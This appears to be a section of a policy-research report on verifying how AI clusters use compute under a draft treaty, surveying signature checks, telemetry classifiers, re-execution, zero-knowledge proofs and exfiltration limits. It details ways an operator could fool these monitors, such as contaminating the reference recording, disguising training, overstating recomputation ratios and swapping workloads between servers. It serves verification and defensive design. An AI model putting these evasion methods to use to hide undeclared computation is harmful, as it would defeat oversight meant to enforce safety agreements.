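In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work using nine readings from the chip's own telemetry, taken once per second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and the classifier was 98.2% accurate. When they left one type of GPU out of the training data, accuracy for undisguised work on that type was above 99%. These results hold only if the operator cannot forge the telemetry, and Rahman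 and Tajdari say preventing forgery would require additional protection in the hardware.

Both classifiers did much worse on some disguised workloads that were absent from their training data, with detection rates as low as 43% and 48%. A rule that Gargiulo and Kulp added for their hardest case raised their classifier's detection rate to at least 98%.

False positives are also a problem on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. On 10,000 chips running only inference, with one verdict per chip every 30 seconds, that rate would produce about 880,000 false positives a day. A verifier could ignore isolated training verdicts and look for many chips that seem to be training at once, but neither study shows how well that would work on thousands of chips.

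Even an error-free classifier of this kind would be of little use for the example operator. The main declared workload is a training run, so the classifier would report training for most of the 90 days, whether or not some of the chips were training a second model.

### Listening for training at the building's meter

Putting a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, investigated whether one meter for a whole facility could detect training. When many chips train one model, they usually calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the facility's power rises and falls with every training step.

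This rhythm drifts because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. In simulations, the detection rate of a test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% with a steady rhythm to 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from passive sonar. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one frame to the next.

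On simulated five-minute recordings, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of recordings in which inference replaced the main training run. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day at least 87% of runs disguised this way still set off an alarm. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train a model equally well by 93–267%.

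All the power recordings came from a simulation, so nobody yet knows how clearly the rhythm would show at a real facility. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it.

### A test of the signature check

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check using measurements from outside the chip, and ran one on a single H200. A probe on the chip's supply cables recorded 23.4 hours of current while it ran a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, and the undeclared work included ordinary training, five kinds of disguised training and non-AI programs.

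The check works as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each window with 25 numbers, such as the share of the current's fluctuations in each frequency range.
2. A program called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work. It splits them into groups at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one window from all the others. An unusual window needs fewer splits and gets a higher score.
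3. A second set of declared recordings determines the threshold, which is the score that 95% of their windows stay below.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and it ends after five windows in a row stay below it.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including all five disguised kinds. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, in which short episodes of training interrupted the declared inference. The check detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began. For the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

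The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the remaining 28 minutes, when the chip was generating text, though a test that short is consistent with a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

Kimpson trained a classifier on the same chip with examples of training, and it also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation. The signature check's main advantage here is therefore that it needs no examples of prohibited work.

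Classifiers trained on someone else's recordings were less dependable. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. One version labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other made this mistake on 2.4% of the prefill windows but missed every instance of one kind of disguised training. Some of these errors may come from the rebuilding, since Kimpson's version reached 91% accuracy on the original data instead of 97%.

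### Why the reference recording decides the result

The recordings of declared work are the check's reference, and Kimpson uses them in two parts. From the first part, the program learns what declared work looks like, and the second part sets the threshold. Kimpson changed each part to see how the check would fail:

| Reference | Result for the 188 hidden episodes | Result for declared work |
|---|---|---|
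| Complete | Detected all of them | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode only, in both parts | An alarm was already active at the start of 164 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode in both parts, idle time only in the second | Missed all of them | No alarms |

The failure in the second row could happen without any cheating, if the inspectors forgot to record the idle chip. Without that recording, the program flags idle time as suspicious. A verifier would soon notice if it looked at the share of time in alarm. The number of alarms would be less revealing, because alarms during idle time hardly ever stopped, so only six began on declared work.

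The third case is more dangerous. The program has not learned from idle time and gives it very high scores, but idle time is now used in setting the threshold, and those scores raise it from 0.63 to 0.79. All the hidden training scores below 0.79, so the monitor raises no alarm, just as it would if the operator were honest and the check were working.

An operator could cause the same kind of failure by training a model while the verifier makes the recording. The threshold is the score that 95% of the windows stay below, so if about 5% of the recording is training, the threshold rises to a score typical of training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, the check no longer flagged any of the disguised workload that most resembled the declaration. Training in the first part also weakened the check, because the program learned to accept it as declared work.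 Declared work caused no more alarms than before in either case.

Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recording and make sure that the operator cannot train during it. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem, because they must establish that a warhead is genuine before they record a template from it for later comparison. For AI chips, getting a genuine recording again depends on whether the inspector can be sure what code is running.

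The verifier should also make recordings on several days. A reference that Kimpson made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the other windows from the same run. The full reference, which combined several sessions, flagged only 0.6% of decode on the test day. The recordings covered five days, so they do not show whether a reference would still be valid after 90 days.

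Finally, the verifier can run known training on the monitored chip as a positive control and check that it raises an alarm. This would have exposed the failure in the third row of the table, where the check flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. A control using ordinary training would not have exposed the contaminated threshold, because the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised workload completely. The control has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training, though only to test the check.

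### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the chip's current did not match the declared work, but this is not evidence of training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. These programs scored in the same range as training, so a higher score does not make training more likely. The check also flagged every window of a run that trained nothing because it calculated updates to a model and then discarded them all.

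Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in the declaration or had a good reason to depart from it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move non-AI programs to other types of chips, or that the two sides could agree on a separate way to verify them.

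At one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, the example cluster would produce about 1,100 an hour, far too many to investigate one by one. For compute accounting, the verifier may not need to, because it can add up the chip-hours that did not match and investigate only if the total is large enough for a violation. If the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of the cluster's declared work, about 130,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained. At 40% of peak rate, that is enough for 1.9 × 10^23 operations, which is well below the draft treaty's prohibition level but above its limit for further training of existing models.

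### What a match leaves open

A matching signature does not prove that the chips performed the claimed number of operations. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. They treat this as an open problem and suggest assessing how practical it would be and whether further measurements could prevent it. Even 10% of the chip-hours that the example operator attributed to its 73-day training run would be enough for 2.5 × 10^24 operations of other work.

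Kimpson's check gives especially little information about the amount of work done. The probe responds only to current that changes more than about 34 times per second, so it misses the steady part of the supply current. The 25 numbers for each window describe the shape of the fluctuations but not their size. Two workloads with the same pattern but different power draw could therefore get the same score. A verifier could add an ordinary power meter to tell them apart, although power draw would again only roughly indicate the operation count.

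### One chip and one small model

The model in Kimpson's experiment was about 1,700 times smaller than the one in the example, and it ran on a single chip. Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, which could make their signatures either more distinctive or more variable. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is somewhat encouraging, but their largest test used eight chips in one server. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could monitor several chips. If each chip needed its own probe, the example cluster would need 10,000.

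Training steps can also take longer than those in these studies. In the simulated facility, the main training run completed a step every 0.7 to 2 seconds. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each step in the training of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second window could not contain a whole step. A verifier could use longer windows, but nobody has shown that the detection rates would stay the same.

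A commercial operator would also have far more to declare. It might serve dozens of models to varying numbers of users and update its software often, and the reference would have to include each workload. Every addition could widen the range of scores that the check has to accept. Scores already overlapped in Kimpson's experiment, where declared work scored as high as 0.68 and one kind of hidden training scored as low as 0.66.

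Kimpson also did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to the check, or the kind of disguised workload that the two earlier classifiers had the most trouble with. Because the declared work was always inference or idle time, the experiment does not show whether a signature check could distinguish a declared training run from the training of another model. The verifier would need to make that distinction for the example operator, whose declaration is mostly one training run.

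## How overstated and badly modelled costs mislead a compliance judgement

A signature check may not distinguish the example operator's training run from the training of another model, so the verifier still has to compare totals. A wrong figure for how much computation or time the declared work takes can make that comparison misleading, even if the verifier has measured the chips perfectly. The operator may have made a false claim about it, or the verifier may have misjudged what honest work requires.

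A verifier can't tell the cause of an error from its size. If it uses the peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic when the run used an 8-bit format, the error is the same size whether the operator lied about the format or the verifier looked up the wrong rate. The verifier can guard against false claims by using evidence that the operator can't easily fake, but to correct its own model it needs better measurements of honest work, which the operator may be glad to supply.

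### How an overstated cost balances the account

In option B, which compares hardware operations, the verifier credits a declared workload with

number of runs × model operations per run × hardware-to-model ratio.

Overstating any of these factors explains operations that the declared work never executed. Suppose the example operator used selective recomputation, with the ratio of 1.04 that Korthikanti and colleagues' printed formula gives, but claims full recomputation. The verifier then credits the run with a ratio of 4/3, which explains about 7.4 × 10^24 operations too many. If the chips spent those operations on an undeclared model, the account still balances:

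| | Credited | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Model operations of the declared run | 2.52 × 10^25 | 2.52 × 10^25 |
| Recomputation | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Undeclared work | None | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | 3.36 × 10^25 | 3.36 × 10^25 |

The undeclared work is more than seven times the draft treaty's prohibition level. (With the corrected ratio of 1.014, the undeclared work would be 8.0 × 10^24.) A better meter would not help, because the true total is exactly what the verifier expects.

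Small overstatements also compound. If the operator overstated each of the three factors by 10%, the total credit would be 33% too high, an excess of 8.3 × 10^24 operations for the example run. Option A, which compares chip-hours, has no separate ratio, but an operator who overstated the model operations by 10% could still account for 10% too many chip-hours.

The operator can also report the right total but lie about what the work was. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference and 20% for training, but uses the whole facility for one training run. If the example cluster ran at 40% of its peak rate, the declared training would come to 6.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, and the actual run would come to 3.1 × 10^25, which is above it. A cloud provider might notice that too many chips were exchanging data, but a developer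 with its own data centre has no provider to notice this.

### Claims that count the same work more than once

Re-executing a sample of the declared work does not reveal that the operator has listed some of it twice, because every copy gives the right results. If a fifth of the example operator's 5.8 × 10^24 operations for inference and smaller jobs were copies, the copies would hide 1.2 × 10^24 operations that the chips spent on something else.

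Baker and colleagues would therefore search the declarations for exact and approximate duplicates and require them to be rare. They reason that an efficient operator would store and reuse results. But a complete ban would catch honest operators, because developers repeat safety tests and reinforcement learning generates many attempts at the same task. The limit on duplicates would probably have to differ by type of work.

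The records of individual forward passes that Cankaya wants would also show when each pass ran and on what hardware. The verifier could then check whether two similar entries refer to two separate calculations, and whether the chip had time for both. This would be more precise than a general limit on duplicates, but it requires trustworthy recording equipment at every cluster.

### Results that needed less computation than claimed

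Some inference results take much less computation to produce than the operator declared. In speculative decoding, a small model often guesses the words that a large model would have chosen, so matching text is weak evidence that the large model ran. If the operator declared 10 trillion tokens of inference with the 280-billion-parameter model but used one with 30 billion parameters, the verifier would count 5.6 × 10^24 operations when the hardware had performed only 6 × 10^23. The difference of 5 × 10^24 operations is five times the draft treaty's limit.

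Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring the operator's intermediate activations to match too. A smaller model may output the same word as the large model, but its layers do not normally pass the same numbers to one another. They expect this check to work better if the operator's code must also follow a standard structure, which leaves less freedom to manipulate the intermediate results.

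They consider unused computation in the declared code harder to detect. The declared program includes steps that its result doesn't need, so the operator can skip them and still produce that result. If the chips did run these steps, the verifier is right to count them, because they used up chip capacity. The account is wrong when the verifier counts steps that were skipped while the chips did something else.

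The program gives the same results with or without the unused steps, so the verifier cannot rely on comparing results and has to judge whether the steps were necessary. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, can flag calculations whose results no other step uses, and a language model can search the code for anything unusual. But developers also keep steps that contribute very little, and an honest programmer may not know which ones the model could do without. Petrie and Aarne also note that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide all questions about how programs behave, though they consider it unclear how much this matters for AI workloads.

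Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by requiring training code to separate the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The verifier could replace the backward pass with its own version and check that the results agree. Simple rules could limit the weight update, so most of the remaining scrutiny could go to the forward pass.

A second check uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its developer uses more parameters, data and computation. A model that performs much worse than its declared computation predicts may have been trained with less. Baker and colleagues warn that these laws are imprecise and may hold only for some kinds of model. If the error falls by 4% whenever computation doubles, overstating the computation by 30% would put the model's error only about 1.5% off the prediction. Poor data or an unsuccessful design could easily have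 the same effect, so this check would at best catch gross exaggeration, and it might cast suspicion on a developer whose model turned out badly.

Petrie and Aarne's secure processors would address unused code more directly. In one version of their proposal, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it, and a secure processor beside the chip recalculates a random part of each result. The record then covers the operations the chip executed, not just those in the program. They estimate that this record might grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, which would be about 780 terabytes for the example cluster over 90 days. The method still needs a lot of research and depends on hardware that does not yet exist at scale.

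### Limiting the hardware-to-model ratio

The simplest protection against an overstated ratio is a cap. If the parties had agreed on a cap of 1.05, the verifier would credit the example run with 2.65 × 10^25 operations, whatever the operator claimed about recomputation. The other 7.1 × 10^24 operations would be left unexplained.

The verifier could also run a few training steps with the operator's original code and memory settings and count the hardware operations. This would give a ratio for the actual workload instead of a general limit, and the operator could keep using full recomputation, but the measurement is useful only if the operator used the same settings throughout the run. A cap is safer for states that distrust each other because it doesn't depend on that condition.

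### What re-execution shows about cost

Baker and colleagues divide the evidence for a declared result into two parts. Faithfulness means that running the declared workload gives the claimed result. Uniqueness means that nobody could in practice have made a faithful declaration without running that workload.

Sampling can establish faithfulness with fairly little computation. Suppose the verifier divides the example run into 10,000 segments, and the operator has falsified 4% of them, equivalent to 10^24 operations. If a false segment always fails when rerun, rerunning about 75 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This takes 1.9 × 10^23 operations, or about 60 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak rate. Building a cluster for this that both sides trust is the hard part, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

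Uniqueness requires additional checks. The verifier can require the starting weights and training data order to be verifiably random, so the operator could not have chosen them to fit a prepared result. It can also check each saved version of the model for memorization of its most recent training data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these checks rest on experience rather than proof and have had only limited testing by researchers.

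Another proposed safeguard is compute accounting. If all of an operator's computation is explained, little is left for producing a convincing false declaration. But compute accounting relies on re-execution to confirm the declarations, so this argument is partly circular. It helps only if some other evidence, such as the random data order, already makes false declarations require a lot of computation.

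Even if the result is faithful and the training run genuine, the verifier cannot be sure how much computation the operator used. Re-running a sample shows how much computation the declared program needs on the verifier's chips, but the operator may have had a faster program that gives the same result. To avoid crediting the operator with too much computation, the verifier would need to know the least computation that could have produced the result, which re-execution does not show.

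Rounding also makes the comparison less exact. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits, so the verifier has to accept small differences. The verifier might accept a less demanding calculation if the tolerance is too wide, and would reject honest work if it is too narrow. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal to check training by replaying random intervals, assumes that someone has set this tolerance honestly before the training starts. It also assumes that the participants want to maximise their expected payoff under the system's rules. That may be reasonable for companies that sell computing services, but a state might accept a large financial loss to develop a forbidden model.

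### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a verifier that a certain model produced a certain output while keeping the model's weights secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists three properties that such a proof needs: an honest operator can prove a true statement, no operator can prove a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

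None of these properties concerns how much computation the operator performed. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation. They also mention proof-of-useful-work schemes, which give a lower bound on the declared work. This helps decide how much credit to give an operator, but it places no upper bound on any other work the chips did.

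Until recently, such proofs were also far too slow for large training runs. The fastest system for language models needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to avoid proving the whole run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the model's design, its starting weights and its data. These commit the developer to a training procedure without revealing it.
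2. During training, the chips also calculate fingerprints of selected intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices record fingerprints of the data that passes between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step, and the developer runs it again from saved weights.
4. The developer then proves that the rerun matches the earlier fingerprints and that a random selection of the individual calculations is correct.

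Compute accounting needs the recording devices because, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, without them all the fingerprints would come from the developer, which could publish a consistent set for computation that never happened. The devices would record only traffic between servers, not the data that chips exchange within a server.

The proposal would make it much harder to make false claims about model operations. But a fingerprint match would not show how often the chips had repeated a calculation, so the verifier would still need to cap the hardware-to-model ratio or check it in another way.

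Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of training, excluding the proofs. Most of this comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. In a test on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. The slowdown would complicate option A. If the verifier knew only that range, about 1.4 million chip-hours would be in doubt on the example cluster, enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations at 40% of peak rate. The operator would have to measure the slowdown on its own system.

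The figures for a large run are estimated rather than measured. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and expect a deployable prototype to take about three years. Their design covers only the main training run of dense models, so it does not yet apply to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

### Limiting what leaves the data centre

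Because the cost of declared work is so hard to establish, the verifier could try to control the results of undeclared work instead. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes routing all traffic to and from the operator's isolated machines through a device that the verifier controls. The device records fingerprints of the encrypted traffic. Later, the verifier picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. Any part that the computation cannot predict might carry information from undeclared work.

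Suppose the example operator's service sends out 10^12 tokens in 90 days, and the permitted computation predicts them well enough to leave only 0.01 bits per token unexplained. The unexplained information then totals 1.25 gigabytes. The weights of a hidden 280-billion-parameter model would take up 560 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the operator could not send them out this way. If one bit per token remained unexplained, the total would be 125 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 60 billion parameters.

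Overstating an operation count doesn't help the operator under this scheme, because the verifier compares outputs and does not add up operations. But the scheme doesn't limit the amount of hidden computation. A calculation that used the cluster for weeks might produce only a few pages, such as the design of a weapon or a better training method, which would easily fit into 1.25 gigabytes. The scheme is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule against building and removing large models than a rule against every forbidden use.

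The device must also record all the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. They add a gateway to remove messages hidden in the timing of the traffic, which fingerprints of the data would not reveal. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their system covers only the tapped wires, so inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody carried a storage drive out of the building.

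*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, also from 2026, takes another approach that avoids counting operations. It proposes checking for compartmentalization, which inference naturally has and the training of leading models necessarily lacks. For the example operator, whose main declared workload is training, this check could not show that the rest of the cluster was idle or did only permitted training.

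### When the verifier's model is wrong

A verifier who uses bad assumptions can reach a wrong verdict even when the declaration is honest. It is easy to get the number format wrong, for example. Kimpson and colleagues list peak rates for the A100 from 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion for INT8, so using the wrong rate could change the result by a factor of up to 32.

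The table shows how several errors would change the account for the example run. The chip-hour cases assume that the verifier otherwise expects an MFU of 32%. The last two cases use the energy figures of 1 and 0.5 picojoules per operation from the earlier comparison of workloads.

| Verifier's error | Effect on the account | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the 8-bit peak rate for a 16-bit run | Half of the chip-hours seem unexplained | False accusation |
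| Uses the 16-bit peak rate for an 8-bit run that is 1.25 times as fast | 18 days are free for 6.3 × 10^24 undeclared operations | Missed violation |
| Expects 32% from a design that honestly reaches 21% | About a third of the chip-hours seem unexplained | False accusation |
| Expects the run to take 90 days when new software finishes it in 81 | 9 days are free for 2.8 × 10^24 undeclared operations | Missed violation |
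| Uses the 8-bit energy figure for 16-bit work | The estimated total is about twice the true one | False accusation |
| Uses the 16-bit energy figure for 8-bit work | The estimated total is about half the true one | Missed violation |

The speed advantage of 1.25 comes from the A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues. At the full theoretical advantage of two, the operator would have 45 days left over and could train a second model of the same size.

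An MFU benchmark can also become outdated without anyone making a false claim. For the example run, a 4% improvement, or just over one percentage point of MFU, would free enough time for 10^24 undeclared operations. Liu and colleagues gained 5.2% with their matrix program, which would exceed this margin if a whole training run sped up by as much. Under a strict treaty, the verifier would therefore have to update its benchmarks after major software releases, and possibly more often.

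Baker and colleagues describe a subtler error that can occur when chips differ. A measurement may show only that a chip did one of several things, such as a certain number of operations for training or a different number for inference. The operator then explains the measurement by showing the results of one of these options. Baker and colleagues illustrate the risk with two servers and deliberately simple numbers:

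| | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations possible for workload A | 100 | 200 |
| Operations possible for workload B | 200 | 100 |

Server 1 ran B and server 2 ran A, which took 400 operations in total. The operator claims that server 1 ran A and server 2 ran B, and declares only 200 operations, presenting 100 of each as evidence. Both claims are consistent with the measurements, so a verifier who checked each server separately would not notice anything wrong.

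Baker and colleagues would require the operator to assign its work efficiently, or nearly so. The operator would then have to run A on server 2 and B on server 1, and 100 operations of each would account for only half of each server's time. Honest operators already have a reason to assign work this way, since they get more out of their machines. But the rule could produce false accusations. An operator might use the slower server because the faster one was under repair or a customer needed an answer immediately, and the verifier would have to accept evidence of such reasons.

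### What an ambiguous finding should trigger

An unexplained gap in the account is a reason to investigate, just like an alarm from a signature check. Suppose a verifier examines 100 accounts, two of which conceal a violation. If its method flags both and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, about five of the seven flagged operators are innocent.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification. If the example operator had a gap of 7.1 × 10^24 operations, it might explain that it had used full recomputation by mistake and provide the memory settings. Studies of arms control have found that permanent consultative commissions help resolve such questions, because experts from both sides can discuss technical problems before they become political.

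If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can investigate the suspicious part of the account more closely by rerunning more segments of the declared work, inspecting more chips or interviewing more employees than would be practical routinely. This also burdens the operator, so honest operators have a reason to prepare their declarations carefully.

The next step would be more intrusive. Automated checks might normally reveal only whether the operator had passed, to protect the operator's secrets. The two sides could agree to release more detail, then let some of the operator's own employees examine the declarations, and eventually let the verifier's staff read the code. An operator may have good commercial reasons to refuse. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors can presume that a state is hiding a violation if it refuses to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement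 could treat refusal as a violation in itself.

In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those machines but would be expensive if the suspicion were wrong. A ten-day pause of the example cluster would cost 2.4 million chip-hours, or $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the suspicion arose only because the verifier used an outdated MFU, it might have to pay compensation, which is another reason to check its assumptions before demanding a shutdown.

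When the International Atomic Energy Agency has an ambiguous finding at a nuclear facility, it commonly responds by re-establishing the physical inventory, that is, how much material is there. This is slow and costly, but the material is usually still available to measure. A verifier can't count past computation again and can only go back to meter readings, saved weights, code and other records, so the operator has to keep these for long enough. That conflicts with a privacy measure that Baker and colleagues propose, under which operators might delete users' data after a few days if the verifier has found no discrepancy. If a discrepancy appeared only in the 90-day total, most of that data would already have been deleted. Keeping a random sample for longer would be a reasonable compromise.

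Some findings will remain ambiguous after an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for these, or penalties that apply only with some probability, to discourage an operator from combining several small violations into a large one. The verifier should also carry unexplained operations from one period to the next. If the example operator left 3 × 10^23 operations unexplained every 90 days, each period's total would be well below the draft treaty's prohibition level, but they would add up to 1.2 × 10^24 after a year.
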